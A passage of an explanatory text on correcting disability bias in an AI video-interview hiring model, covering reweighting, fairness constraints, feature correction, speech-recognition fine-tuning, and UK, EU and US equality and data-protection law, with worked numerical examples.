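Reweighting gives some training examples more influence than others so that group and outcome are no longer linked in the training data. Kamiran and Calders set out the standard version in *Data Preprocessing Techniques for Classification without Discrimination* (2012). Each person receives a weight that depends on their group, a, and their label, y:

weight = P(a) × P(y) ÷ P(a, y)

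P(a) is the share of people who are in group a, P(y) is the share with label y, and P(a, y) is the share with both. If group and label were unrelated, P(a, y) would equal P(a) × P(y). A combination rarer than that product gets a weight above 1, and a more common one gets a weight below 1.

Suppose the vendor has records of 10,000 past applicants, 600 of whom disclosed a disability, and may lawfully train on their answers. Recruiters hired 60 of the 600 (10%) and 1,880 of the other 9,400 (20%), or 19.4% overall. Each disabled person they hired gets a weight of 0.06 × 0.194 ÷ 0.006 = 1.94.

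| | People | Weight | Weighted number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disabled, hired | 60 | 1.94 | 116.4 |
| Disabled, rejected | 540 | 0.90 | 483.6 |
| Other, hired | 1,880 | 0.97 | 1,823.6 |
| Other, rejected | 7,520 | 1.01 | 7,576.4 |

The weighted hiring rate is now 116.4 ÷ 600 = 19.4% for disabled applicants and 1,823.6 ÷ 9,400 = 19.4% for the others, although no label has changed. During training, the computer multiplies each person's error by their weight, so a mistake about a disabled person whom recruiters hired counts almost twice as much as before. If the original model penalised long pauses partly because recruiters had hired few people with speech impairments, the penalty should shrink. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a set of information sheets on fairness methods, points out that the method works with any model that can use the weights.

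Equal rates in the weighted data do not guarantee equal results from the model. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) trained models with and without reweighting on 3,000 simulated datasets for each of six conditions. In the condition closest to the hiring example, 7% of the minority group had a positive outcome, compared with 10% of everyone else. Reweighting narrowed the gap in positive predictions from 3.8 percentage points to 1.7. The share of actual positives that the model missed fell by 11.2 points in the minority group and rose by 2.0 points among everyone else.

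The smaller group moves further because both groups move towards the overall average, which lies close to the larger group's rate. For a standard logistic regression that includes group membership as an input, Ionescu and colleagues give the size of the shift as

logit P(Y = 1) − logit P(Y = 1 | G = g), where logit p = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

In the hiring example, this is +0.77 for disabled applicants and −0.04 for the others. If the original model gave an applicant a 20% chance of being hired, the new chance would be about 35% if the applicant is disabled and 19.4% if not.

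But the video model doesn't receive disability as an input, so reweighting can affect its scores only through features that correlate with disability, such as pauses and transcription failures. This makes the effect of reweighting harder to predict. If no feature correlates with disability, reweighting will change very little.

### Small groups and extreme weights

Suppose 24 of the 600 disabled applicants had a speech impairment and recruiters hired one of them. If the vendor treats these 24 people as a separate group, the person hired gets a weight of 24 × 0.194 ÷ 1 = 4.66, and each of the 23 rejected gets 0.84. If recruiters had hired two of the 24, each of them would get a weight of 2.33. If they had hired nobody, the formula would divide by zero. The training data would then contain no successful applicant with a speech impairment, and reweighting cannot add one.

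A weight of 4.66 makes the model's results less stable, because most of what it learns about successful applicants with speech impairments comes from a single recording. If that person also happened to have ten years' experience in sales, the model might credit sales experience with the success. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

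The effective sample size for this group is 24² ÷ 37.9, or about 15, so the 24 weighted people provide roughly as much information as 15 people with equal weights. *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of the field, advises developers who use reweighting to check that the model is stable. The vendor can do this by retraining the model on several resampled versions of the data and measuring how much the scores of people with speech impairments change.

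Capping the weights limits the instability. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (Surana, 2026) used a related weighting scheme on online comments and capped weights at 50 so that rare groups would not dominate training. In the hiring example, a cap of 3 would make training more stable but undo part of the correction, leaving the weighted hiring rate for people with speech impairments at about 13%.

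Extreme weights may also affect privacy by making heavily weighted records easier targets for membership inference attacks. In these attacks, someone tries to find out whether a particular person's record was in the training data, often by checking whether the model is unusually confident about that person. If the vendor trained on a panel made up entirely of people who stammer, confirming that someone's record was in the data would reveal that they stammer. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues, 2026) found no uniform increase in risk from five fairness methods, including reweighting. The effect depended on the type of model, the size of the group and the method. Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training to hide any one person's influence, reliably reduced the risk but left the model little better than guessing for some groups, often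 the underrepresented ones.

The weights can reveal that a person is disabled. In the table above, only disabled people who were hired have a weight of 1.94, so a vendor that deletes the disability column but keeps the weights still holds disability data.

### Other ways to use disability data in training

Oversampling repeats records from an underrepresented combination of group and label. If the vendor adds 75 copies to the 60 records of disabled people whom recruiters hired, the training data will contain 135 hires among 675 records of disabled people, or 20%, the same rate as for everyone else. The copies contain no new information, so oversampling shares reweighting's problem with small groups. New recordings from volunteers are more useful because they cover more of the ways people speak. Like reweighting, oversampling requires a group label for each training record.

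A fairness constraint changes what the training process tries to achieve. Ordinary training minimises the average error. Constrained training minimises it subject to a limit, ε, on the gap between groups:

|P(Ŷ = 1 | G = a) − P(Ŷ = 1 | G = b)| ≤ ε

Some methods replace the fixed limit with a penalty that grows with the gap. Others, such as the exponentiated gradient method, train the model repeatedly, reweighting the examples each time. The vendor can choose which gap to limit. A constraint on true positive rates targets suitable applicants whom the model rejects, but it relies on labels that correctly record who was suitable. It also needs enough people in each group, because one different result can substantially change a gap calculated from 24 people.

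Fair representations are versions of the data from which a developer has tried to remove group information. In one common design, an encoder turns each person's features into a new set of numbers, and a second model, called an adversary, predicts the person's group from them. The encoder is trained to make the group hard for the adversary to predict while keeping whatever helps predict the label. The result depends on which groups the adversary is trained to predict. If its only labels are "disabled" and "not disabled", it may fail to detect a rare speech impairment, and the encoder is then not trained to remove the signs of one. Removing group information can also do harm. For example, a CV may keep an employment gap but lose the mention of cancer treatment that explains it.

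Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), minimises the average error of whichever group has the highest. Suppose the average error is 0.9 for the 24 people with speech impairments and 0.4 for everyone else. Ordinary training minimises the overall average, which is 0.401, and improving results for the 24 would barely lower it. Worst-group training minimises the 0.9 instead. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, 2019) reports gains of 10 to 40 percentage points in worst-group accuracy on language and image tasks. Those gains required strong regularisation, meaning limits that stop a model from memorising its training data. Without these limits, a large neural network can fit every training example perfectly and still fail on new members of the worst-off group.

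The method requires the developer to define the groups in advance. It also assumes that labels are about equally reliable in each group, as the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains. If recruiters judged applicants who stammer less consistently than others, that group's error would stay high whatever the model predicted, and training would focus on fitting the recruiters' inconsistent judgments.

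All of these methods can also change what a score means. Surana compared ordinary training, reweighting and worst-group training on comments that mentioned different identities, none of them a disability. Under ordinary training, the model's confidence was less reliable for comments that mentioned an identity than for other comments. Reweighting widened that difference for all eight identities and roughly tripled it in the worst cases. Worst-group training removed the difference, but only by making the model's confidence unreliable for every comment. A recruiter should therefore not treat a score of 80 from a retrained model as an 80% chance that the applicant is suitable, unless the vendor has checked this separately for each group.

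Undisclosed disabilities weaken all of these methods. An applicant who did not disclose a stammer counts as one of the 9,400 others, so their rejection trains the model to associate pauses with failure, even among people without a disability. If applicants with the most severe impairments disclose least often, the correction will be based mainly on data from people who needed it less.

### The few experiments on disability

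Very little research has tested these methods on disability. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024) reviewed 142 publications that used 36 datasets in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*. Only three of the datasets included disability or health conditions, and none of the experiments used that information as a protected characteristic. A dataset from the Open University in Britain records whether students declared a disability, but according to *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021), researchers have used gender as its protected characteristic.

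*ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compares ten fairness methods on six tasks, three of which include disability. But its main measure gives the result for whichever group is furthest from the average, so it doesn't isolate the effect on disabled people. *MAFIA* (2024) tested a way of reducing several biases in language models at once. Its one relevant result is for 511 comments mentioning psychiatric or mental illness. On these, the method improved a toxicity filter's ability to separate abusive from harmless comments by 1.33%, the smallest gain among nine groups. The method had not specifically targeted bias about mental illness.

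The most informative results come from speech recognition. In *Fairness Evaluation of Edge-AI Implementation for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech ASR*, Bhattacharjee, Deka and colleagues (2026) retrained a small version of OpenAI's Whisper on recordings of children aged 9 to 13. Some had a cleft lip and palate, a gap in the lip and the roof of the mouth that can make speech nasal and hard to understand. The researchers kept the training set at about 280 recordings and varied the mix of recordings from children with and without clefts. The table shows the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken.

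| Recordings used in training | Typical speech | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Typical speech only | 4.8% | 16.2% | 42.1% | 80.6% |
| Typical, mild and moderate | 4.8% | 7.9% | 20.5% | 59.5% |
| All four in equal shares | 4.8% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 55.0% |
| Cleft speech only | 6.0% | 9.9% | 18.5% | 58.3% |

Replacing three quarters of the typical recordings with cleft speech greatly reduced errors for children with clefts and left the error rate for typical speech unchanged. An earlier paper, *Improving ASR Fairness for Cleft Lip and Palate Speech* (Bhattacharjee, Mishra and colleagues, 2025), found a similar benefit in two languages. The best mix reduced the error rate from 37.6% to 25.5% in Kannada and from 35.7% to 21.7% in English.

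However, adding severe speech to the mix reduced errors for children with severe impairments but increased them for those with moderate ones, probably because it left fewer recordings of moderate speech. A single "cleft" label would have hidden this trade-off. The test set had only 66 recordings at each level of severity, so small differences between the mixes may be due to chance. Even with the best mix, the system got more than half the words wrong for severe speech, far too many for a fair interview score. The experiment changed which real recordings the system was trained on, so it is better evidence about collecting varied data than about reweighting or copying existing records.

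### One weight for unlike groups

*AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* (2018) describes the extreme diversity of disabilities as a major difference from age, gender and race. A single weight for "disabled and hired" doesn't account for that diversity and can widen the gap between disability groups. Suppose the 600 disabled applicants are 100 wheelchair users and 500 people with other disabilities, and recruiters hired 30 from each group.

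| | Hired | Original hiring rate | Weighted hiring rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wheelchair users | 30 of 100 | 30% | 48% |
| Other disabled applicants | 30 of 500 | 6% | 12% |
| All disabled applicants | 60 of 600 | 10% | 19.4% |

The combined rate matches that of non-disabled applicants, but the gap between the two disability groups has grown from 24 percentage points to 36. Wheelchair users make up only a sixth of the disabled applicants and were already doing better than non-disabled applicants, yet they receive half of the weight added to disabled people whom recruiters hired.

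Calculating separate weights for each disability group would bring both groups to 19.4%, but that would lower wheelchair users from 30%. Ionescu and colleagues simulated this situation with a minority group that had a higher true rate than the majority, 13.5% compared with 10%. After reweighting, the model missed 36.8% of the minority's positive cases, up from 30.7%. About three quarters of the apparent improvement in equality came from making results worse for the minority. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 percentage points, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the change.

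*Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (2025) also notes that each additional yes-or-no characteristic doubles the number of separate weights. Six yes-or-no impairments and a yes-or-no outcome would produce 128 combinations, many of them with no records.

A workable compromise is to group people by how the system fails them. The vendor could combine people with speech impairments and deaf people whose speech the software transcribes badly, apply the weights to that group and leave wheelchair users at a weight of 1. This departs from the original formula and requires the vendor to find out who is being disadvantaged before applying the weights. The vendor should then check the results for each impairment within the combined group, because the weights may still help people with one impairment and harm people with another.

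### Past decisions as labels

Reweighting equalises past hiring rates but does not change any past decision. Suppose 120 of the 600 disabled applicants were suitable, and recruiters hired only the 60 whose impairments were barely noticeable. After reweighting, those 60 count as 116, close to the correct total. But the other 60 suitable applicants are still in the data as rejections, each with a weight of 0.90. The model learns to accept more disabled people like the ones recruiters hired, but it still learns to treat a noticeable stammer as a reason for rejection.

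Testing the new model on the same kind of labels won't reveal the problem. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), a study of CV screening, describes an experiment by Sariola and colleagues with data from a field study of age discrimination. Models trained after equalising the hiring rates of different age groups looked fair on the usual measures. But when the researchers corrected the biased labels in the test data, a 10% disparity remained, and in some conditions the discrimination appeared to reverse direction.

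Biased labels can also make a good correction look bad. If the retrained model passes one of the 60 people whom recruiters wrongly rejected, that counts as an error in testing. Part of the drop in accuracy that developers often report after a fairness correction may therefore be reduced agreement with prejudiced decisions.

Defenders of reweighting can argue that a rough correction is better than none. Ionescu and colleagues accept that raising a group's predictions may repair harm when the labels undercount its true positives, and 116 weighted hires are much closer to 120 than 60 are. The argument is fair if there is independent evidence that recruiters discriminated. Without such evidence, the vendor is assuming that disabled and non-disabled applicants were equally suitable, which the hiring records cannot confirm.

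Better labels address the problem directly. A panel with written criteria could reassess the 600 disabled applicants and a random sample of the others, ideally using checked transcripts so that transcription errors don't affect its judgement. If reassessing everyone is too expensive, the panel's decisions can be reserved for testing. Defrance and colleagues take this approach with data on 856 school students. They train models on people's guesses about how the students would do, then test the models against the students' actual results.

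Job performance has two weaknesses as a training label, although it may seem more objective than hiring decisions. The employer has no performance records for people it rejected, and a disabled employee's record may reflect the lack of an adjustment at work. If a manager gave a deaf employee low marks for contributions to meetings without captions, training on those marks would carry that disadvantage into the model.

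### Harm to other members of the group

A model that isn't given people's disability status can only help disabled people by rewarding features associated with disability. In *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* (2017), Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley show how this can go wrong by simulating an employer that had hired purely on work experience, which averaged 11 years for men and 5 for women. The data also recorded hair length, which was irrelevant to the job but tended to be greater for women. Constraining the model to hire men and women at equal rates, without giving it each person's sex, made it favour long hair. Some short-haired women with more than 12 years' experience lost jobs they would otherwise have got, and some long-haired men with less experience were hired instead.

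The researchers found the same effect in records of about 9,000 applicants to a US master's programme in computer science. The admissions decisions showed almost no gap between men and women, so the researchers created one by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. They then trained a model with a fairness constraint to correct the gap. Of the 43 applicants rejected only because of the constraint, 5 were women whose other characteristics resembled those of male applicants. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds that such a method rewards applicants in fields that women have traditionally chosen and penalises those in fields dominated by men, including the women who entered them.

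In the video interview, pauses could have the same role as hair length. Suppose 30 of the 40 applicants with a speech impairment take long pauses, and so do 96 of the 960 others. A constrained model might start to reward long pauses, which would benefit 126 people, 96 of whom have no speech impairment. The 10 applicants whose impairment affects their speech in some other way would gain nothing, and they would face more competition if the number of places is fixed.

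Lipton and colleagues also warn that these methods encourage developers to add features that reveal group membership, even if those features don't help predict ability. For disability, that would mean collecting more signs of people's impairments, which would raise data protection problems. The researchers argue for using the characteristic openly, with a separate pass mark for each group, which keeps the best-qualified people in each group ranked highest within it.

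The usual argument for hiding the characteristic is that using it openly may be unlawful, which is a much weaker argument for disability in Britain. A better one is that an improved model can help applicants who do not disclose a disability, which separate pass marks cannot do. The vendor can also limit the harm by removing irrelevant features before it applies a constraint. It should then run the old and new models on the same test recordings and review the case of every suitable person with a speech impairment whose result changes from a pass to a fail.

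### The position under equality law

In the UK, an employer that uses a reweighted model faces little legal risk from non-disabled applicants. If a non-disabled applicant's score drops from 66 to 64 after retraining and misses the pass mark, section 13(3) of the Equality Act prevents them from claiming that the employer directly discriminated by favouring disabled people. They have no obvious claim for indirect discrimination either, because those rules protect people with a particular disability. An employer that retrained a model to favour one sex would be in a weaker position. Binns and Kirkham explain that, for other characteristics, the law allows some positive action but not positive discrimination, with especially strict limits in employment.

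The same rule protects the ten-point bonus for people with speech impairments, so use during development is easier to justify mainly because of its effect on other disabled people. If a blind applicant loses a place because of the bonus, the employer has treated two disabled people differently because of their disabilities. The blind applicant may then have a claim for direct discrimination, which the employer normally can't justify. A retrained model applies the same criteria to both applicants, so the blind applicant would usually have to claim indirect discrimination, and the employer could defend the model as a proportionate way of choosing suitable staff.

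The employer could lose this advantage if the model used a feature that matched disability exactly. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), a council offered free swimming to people who had reached state pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The House of Lords held that this discriminated directly against a 61-year-old man, although the rule did not mention sex and the council meant well. Pause length is far from an exact match, since many fluent speakers pause and some people with speech impairments do not, but a feature designed to detect stammering would be much closer.

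Retraining can also strengthen disabled applicants' claims about the original model. If a reweighted version selects equally good candidates and rejects fewer suitable disabled people, the employer will struggle to show that the old version was proportionate. The employer can't escape responsibility through its contract with the vendor, because the Act overrides terms that would exclude its protections. The vendor may also be liable since, as Binns and Kirkham point out, the Act covers anyone who instructs, causes or induces someone else to discriminate. The employer must still make reasonable adjustments for an applicant whom the retrained model assesses wrongly.

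The EU's employment directive has no equivalent of section 13(3), so using the same rule for everyone is more useful in the EU. An employer can present retraining as an improvement to a selection method, without having to show that national law allows a bonus for disabled applicants. It must still consider differences between disability groups, because the EU's Court of Justice held in 2021 that the directive can cover unequal treatment among disabled people. That case concerned a Polish hospital that paid an allowance to some disabled workers but not others.

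In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act gives non-disabled applicants no claim against a model that favours disabled people, but the vendor takes on more legal risk if it also corrects for race or sex in the same training run. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against a city that had discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam because too few Black and Hispanic candidates would have been promoted. The court distinguished discarding results from designing a fair test in advance, and Lipton and colleagues see development-time methods as broadly in line with that distinction. A vendor that wants to rely on it should finish retraining before applicants take the interview, and should not rescore people who already have results.

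## Finding and correcting features that misread disabled people

Retraining changes how much weight a model gives to its measurements, but it doesn't change the measurements themselves. If the software records a stammer as hesitation, a retrained model still receives the wrong information about people who stammer. Feature correction removes, re-measures or replaces a feature that misrepresents disabled people, and it often needs very little disability data.

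### Three questions about each feature

The vendor and the employer should go through the model's features one at a time and ask:

1. What should the feature measure?
2. Does it measure that for people in each disability group?
3. Does the job need it?

For the video interview, the answers might be:

| Feature | What it should measure | How it can misread people | Whether the job needs it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
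| Speaking rate | Ease of speaking | People with weak speech muscles speak slowly | Rarely |
| Pause length | Hesitation | A stammer can stop someone from starting a word they have already chosen | Rarely |
| Share of words transcribed | Clear speech | The figure depends on the software as well as the speaker | Listeners may need to understand the person, but software doesn't |
| Content of the answer | Knowledge and experience | The model reads a faulty transcript | Yes |

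The third question is often the quickest to answer, and it can make testing unnecessary. If an accountant can do the job well while pausing often, the vendor can drop pause length without measuring anyone's pauses. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, applies the same question to any screening tool under US civil rights law: "does it actually measure what the job requires?" The employer should answer by looking at the job's tasks, because a phrase such as "good communication skills" is too vague to test. A call centre worker has to explain things so that callers understand them, and someone who stammers may do that very well.

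A proxy is a feature that correlates with disability, so a model can use it in place of the missing disability field. Some proxies are legitimate. Typing speed, for example, correlates with several hand impairments, but a live captioner has to type fast. Correlation therefore helps the vendor choose which features to check, but the vendor still has to find out whether each one causes unfairness. Deleting every proxy would remove much useful information.

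A yes-or-no disability question can hide a proxy just as it can hide a gap in pass rates. In the example, 200 of the 1,000 applicants answered yes to a general question. If 30 of the 40 applicants with a speech impairment take long pauses, as do 10% of everyone else, long pauses have a correlation of 0.38 with having a speech impairment but only 0.16 with answering yes. Pause length may therefore not look worth investigating if only the yes-or-no answers are available.

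### Checking a feature in each group

The most direct check is to compare the feature with a better measurement of the same thing. For transcripts, someone used to listening to stammered speech can transcribe 20 recordings of applicants who stammer and 20 of other applicants. If the software gets 28% of the words wrong in the first set and 6% in the second, the content scores for the first set are unreliable too, because the model calculates them from the transcripts.

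An error of this kind can be given a misleading label. According to HR Dive, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued in a complaint against the software company Intuit and the interview company HireVue that automated speech recognition may assess deaf applicants' speech inaccurately. According to Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025), a deaf employee who had applied for promotion allegedly received automated feedback with advice to "practice active listening". If so, the employer should ask what the software measured and then labeled as listening.

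A feature can also be perfectly accurate and still mean something different for one group. The way to find this out is to compare how well the feature predicts the outcome in each group. For the lenders' models that reward correct capital letters, Binns and Kirkham cite a 2020 paper by Berg and colleagues. Their argument that the link with creditworthiness may not hold for people with dyslexia is plausible, but they offer no repayment figures for dyslexic borrowers. A lender that wanted to test it would need a table like this one, which uses invented numbers:

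| | Correct capitals | Repaid | Wrong capitals | Repaid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No dyslexia | 7,200 | 6,840 (95%) | 1,800 | 1,530 (85%) |
| Dyslexia | 400 | 372 (93%) | 600 | 558 (93%) |
| All borrowers | 7,600 | 7,212 (95%) | 2,400 | 2,088 (87%) |

The use of capital letters predicts repayment among borrowers without dyslexia but not among those with it. A model trained on both groups together learns only their combined repayment rates, so it estimates that a dyslexic borrower who misplaces capitals has an 87% chance of repaying, when the true figure is 93%. If the lender requires at least a 90% chance, it refuses 60% of the dyslexic borrowers who would have repaid (558 of 930), compared with 18% of the other borrowers who would have repaid (1,530 of 8,370).

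The lender has a real reason to want the feature, because if it accepted the 2,400 borrowers who use capital letters incorrectly, 312 of them would not repay. It should look for a feature that separates borrowers who repay from those who don't in both groups, such as whether they have paid earlier bills on time.

Comparisons like this need more people than a transcript check does. If a feature has a correlation of 0.4 with suitability for the job in a sample of 20 people, the 95% interval runs from about −0.05 to 0.72, so the feature could be useless or excellent. With a paid panel of 60, the interval narrows to about 0.16 to 0.59. If the only recorded outcome is the recruiters' decisions, a strong correlation with pause length may just mean that the recruiters disliked pauses.

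Disabled testers can find problems that neither check would reveal. Someone who stammers may avoid a difficult word by choosing a vaguer one, so the transcript is accurate but the answer seems less expert. A countdown clock may make the stammer worse. Testers should complete the whole interview under normal conditions and then see their transcripts and scores, to point out where the software misread them. Several people with the same impairment should take part, because one person's experience may be unusual.

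### What a correction does to the scores

Suppose the interview score combines two features, each on a scale from 0 to 100:

score = 0.6 × content + 0.4 × fluency

An applicant who stammers gets 80 for content and 20 for fluency. The overall score is 0.6 × 80 + 0.4 × 20 = 56, below the pass mark of 65. With a fluency score of 20, an applicant needs 95 for content to pass, while someone with the average fluency score of 70 needs only 62.

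The employer could remove fluency and use the content score alone, which gives this applicant 80. Or it could replace the applicant's fluency score with the average of 70, which gives 48 + 28 = 76. It could also measure something closer to what the job requires. For example, trained listeners could rate how easily they can follow each answer, and this clarity rating would replace fluency for everyone. The table adds two more applicants and gives the three hypothetical clarity ratings of 75, 60 and 85.

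| Correction | Stammers: content 80, fluency 20 | Stammers: content 62, fluency 20 | Doesn't stammer: content 60, fluency 90 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 56, fails | 45, fails | 72, passes |
| Remove fluency for everyone | 80, passes | 62, fails | 60, fails |
| Substitute 70 for applicants who stammer | 76, passes | 65, passes | 72, passes |
| Use clarity instead, for everyone | 78, passes | 61, fails | 70, passes |

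Removing fluency from the score means that the third applicant, who passed because fluent speech made up for a weaker answer, now fails. If the job doesn't require fluency, this isn't unfair, because the applicant's advantage had nothing to do with the work. If the job does require something that fluency partly measures, such as holding an audience's attention, the employer has discarded useful information. The employer may also have harmed another disabled person, since the third applicant could have a brain injury that affects memory for detail but not speech. After a correction, the employer therefore has to repeat the comparison for every disability group, including those that had no problem before.

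The employer may also need to change the pass mark. Content scores have a different average and spread from the combined scores, so 65 no longer represents the same standard. A pass mark of 60 would let all three applicants through, along with other people who gave weaker answers, so recruiters would have to hold more interviews.

Substituting 70 leaves the third applicant's score unchanged, but it is only a guess at how fluent the other two would have been rated without a stammer. If fluency and content scores usually rise together, someone who scored 80 for content would probably have scored above 70 for fluency. The vendor could predict the missing score from the content score, but content would then in effect count for more than 60% of that person's result.

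In a real model with dozens of features, deleting one may not be enough. When the vendor removes pause length and retrains, the model may give more weight to recording length or words per minute, which a stammer also affects. The vendor should test the retrained model on the same recordings. If the gap has hardly changed, the vendor should treat all the timing features as a group.

### How much disability data each correction takes

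The four kinds of correction make different demands on the applicant's privacy.

| Correction | Does the employer need to know that this applicant is disabled? | Who benefits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the feature | No | Everyone it misreads |
| Re-measure it, with better speech recognition or untimed tasks | No | Everyone whom the new method reads better |
| Substitute a neutral value | Usually | People who disclose |
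| Let the person correct the data | No, if everyone can do it | People who notice the error and have time to fix it |

The first two help applicants who have not disclosed a disability, which is a strong reason to try them first. They can also help people who aren't disabled. Better speech recognition may help someone with an unfamiliar accent, and an untimed task may help an applicant with a slow internet connection. Volunteers can supply any disability data the vendor needs during development.

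Substituting a neutral value for people known to stammer, or sending them to a separate model built for their speech, uses disability data at decision time. Speech recognisers can give a confidence score for each word, so the vendor could reduce the need for disclosure by leaving fluency out of the applicant's score whenever confidence falls below a set level, whether the cause is a speech impairment or traffic noise. This works only if low confidence reliably accompanies errors, because the rule would miss any errors made with high confidence. The vendor would have to check this for each disability group.

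Making a task untimed gives people who stammer time to finish their answers, but it doesn't help if the software still measures their pauses.

### Whether better speech recognition solves the problem

Vendors can now substantially reduce transcription errors by fine-tuning an existing recogniser, or training it further on a particular kind of speech. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) used about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 people in the Speech Accessibility Project. On 41 people whose voices were not in the training data, the share of characters that the recogniser got wrong fell from 12.2% to 6.1%. It fell from 20.4% to 8.5% for speakers with cerebral palsy and from 7.5% to 4.8% for those with Parkinson's disease, although the uncertainty intervals for the Parkinson's group overlap.

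Those averages are too optimistic for a job interview, where the answers are unlikely to match sentences in the recogniser's training data. Volunteers in the project often read the same prompts, and in a separate analysis the fine-tuned recogniser did much better on sentences that were in its training data. For new speakers, it got 2.6% of characters wrong in those sentences and 6.4% in unfamiliar ones. The next table shows results for unfamiliar sentences only, with speakers grouped by how many errors a different recogniser, Whisper, made on their speech.

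| Whisper's error rate | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Errors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5% to 15% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15% to 30% | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The speakers the software understood least gained the most, but the recogniser still gets nearly a third of their characters wrong, about 16 times the rate for the speakers who are easiest to understand. An answer transcribed that badly can't be scored fairly on content. Nguyen and colleagues also found that several changes that didn't affect the average made results worse for slow or severely affected speakers, so a vendor should check results for those speakers separately after each update. They did not test whether the remaining error rates are low enough for practical use, and they recommend evaluating such systems with the people who will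 use them.

None of those recordings came from a project group for people who stammer, and stammering creates different difficulties for a recogniser. *STEAMROLLER* (2026), a system for people who stammer, reports a smaller gain. Fine-tuning a small version of Whisper reduced the word error rate from 21.5% to 18.3%, or only to 20.9% with a different training setting. In *Stuttering-Aware Automatic Speech Recognition for Indonesian Language* (2026), fine-tuning Whisper on artificially stammered speech reduced errors on stammered speech without making fluent speech harder to recognise. Training on stammered speech alone worked better than mixing in fluent recordings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that adding cleft speech to the training data did not harm recognition of typical speech. An employer therefore has little reason to fear that a recogniser adapted to impaired speech will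 work less well for other applicants, though it should still check.

For stammered speech, the vendor also has to decide what counts as a correct transcript. If a person says "I, I, I managed the team", a word-for-word transcript includes every repetition. A model that scores writing quality may then give the answer a lower score, even though the speech recogniser made no mistakes. If the score is meant to measure content, the transcript should contain what the person meant to say.

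Adapting a recogniser to one person can do more than adapting it to a group. In *DIY Customized Speech Recognition for a Person with Speech Disabilities*, Condado and Lobo (2026) fine-tuned two versions of Whisper on a few hundred recordings of Condado's voice. Condado has cerebral palsy and dysarthria, which is difficulty controlling the muscles used for speech. On 100 new utterances, the larger version's word error rate fell from 30% to 12% and the smaller version's from 49% to 17%. Because the study tested only one speaker, it provides little evidence of how well the method would work for other people.

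An employer could not reasonably ask an applicant for hundreds of recordings before an interview, and would hold a lot of disability data if it collected them. But the applicant could use a recogniser they already have. Condado built a phone application that turns his speech into a synthetic voice as he talks, with all the processing done on equipment he controls. An employer that accepts a transcript or synthetic voice from such a tool can score a more accurate version of the applicant's answer without receiving the training recordings.

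Error rates also understate one serious kind of mistake. Condado and Lobo cite research by Koenecke and colleagues showing that Whisper sometimes invents whole phrases, and does so more often for people with aphasia. One invented sentence among hundreds of correct words barely changes the error rate, but it could decide the result if it has the applicant admitting to missing deadlines. In addition to measuring the error rate, the vendor should have someone read a sample of transcripts for invented content.

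### Letting people correct their own data

The simplest safeguard is to show every applicant the transcript before the software scores it. Someone whose "ten years in sales" became "ten ears and sails" can fix the error in a few seconds without mentioning a disability. Applicants might also use this step to improve their answers, so the employer can keep the original recording and check the edited transcript against it when an applicant changes more than a few words. The correction screen must also work for people who use screen readers or find written text difficult, or it will create a new disadvantage.

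If the employer doesn't offer this, an applicant in the EU or the UK can rely on Article 16 of the GDPR, the right to rectification, which lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected and incomplete data completed, including by adding a statement. A transcript that misreports an applicant's words is clearly inaccurate. In *Nowak*, a 2017 case about an accountancy exam, the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's answers are personal data, but that the candidate can't use the right to rectification to change wrong answers after the exam. An applicant can therefore have transcription errors corrected but can't replace a poor answer with a better one.

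The right is much weaker against inferences. Binns and Kirkham explain that an inference may count as an opinion, which Article 16 does not necessarily cover. In the example, the recording may accurately show that the applicant paused for four seconds. The mistake is treating the pause as a lack of fluency, and the employer can reply that a score of 20 correctly records what the model calculated. Binns and Kirkham think the applicant could still add information that puts the score in context or contradicts it, such as a note explaining the stammer. But the note discloses the disability, and adding it to the file doesn't require the model to take it into account.

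Corrections may also come too late. Applicants usually have to ask for a copy of their data before they can find a mistake in it. An organisation normally has one month to answer that request and another month to answer the request for correction, by which time someone else may have the job. Binns and Kirkham acknowledge that people need resources to use these rights, so the benefits may go to disabled people who are already better off, but they regard using the rights as often much easier than suing for discrimination. For an employer that wants accurate scores, giving every applicant a correction screen is more useful than waiting for individual requests.

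### When the trait itself is in dispute

Stammering and fluency are a relatively easy case, because most people would accept that pauses are a poor measure of someone's knowledge. Choosing a correction is harder when the test is meant to measure something that a disability affects. On 6 October 2026, the ACLU and its Northern California affiliate asked California's Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, a company that sells hiring tests. The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test of emotional intelligence. According to Criteria's *Emotify Information Brief* (2020), in one of the test's three parts candidates see a face and a word and decide whether the word matches the emotion. There are 30 rounds, with three seconds for each.

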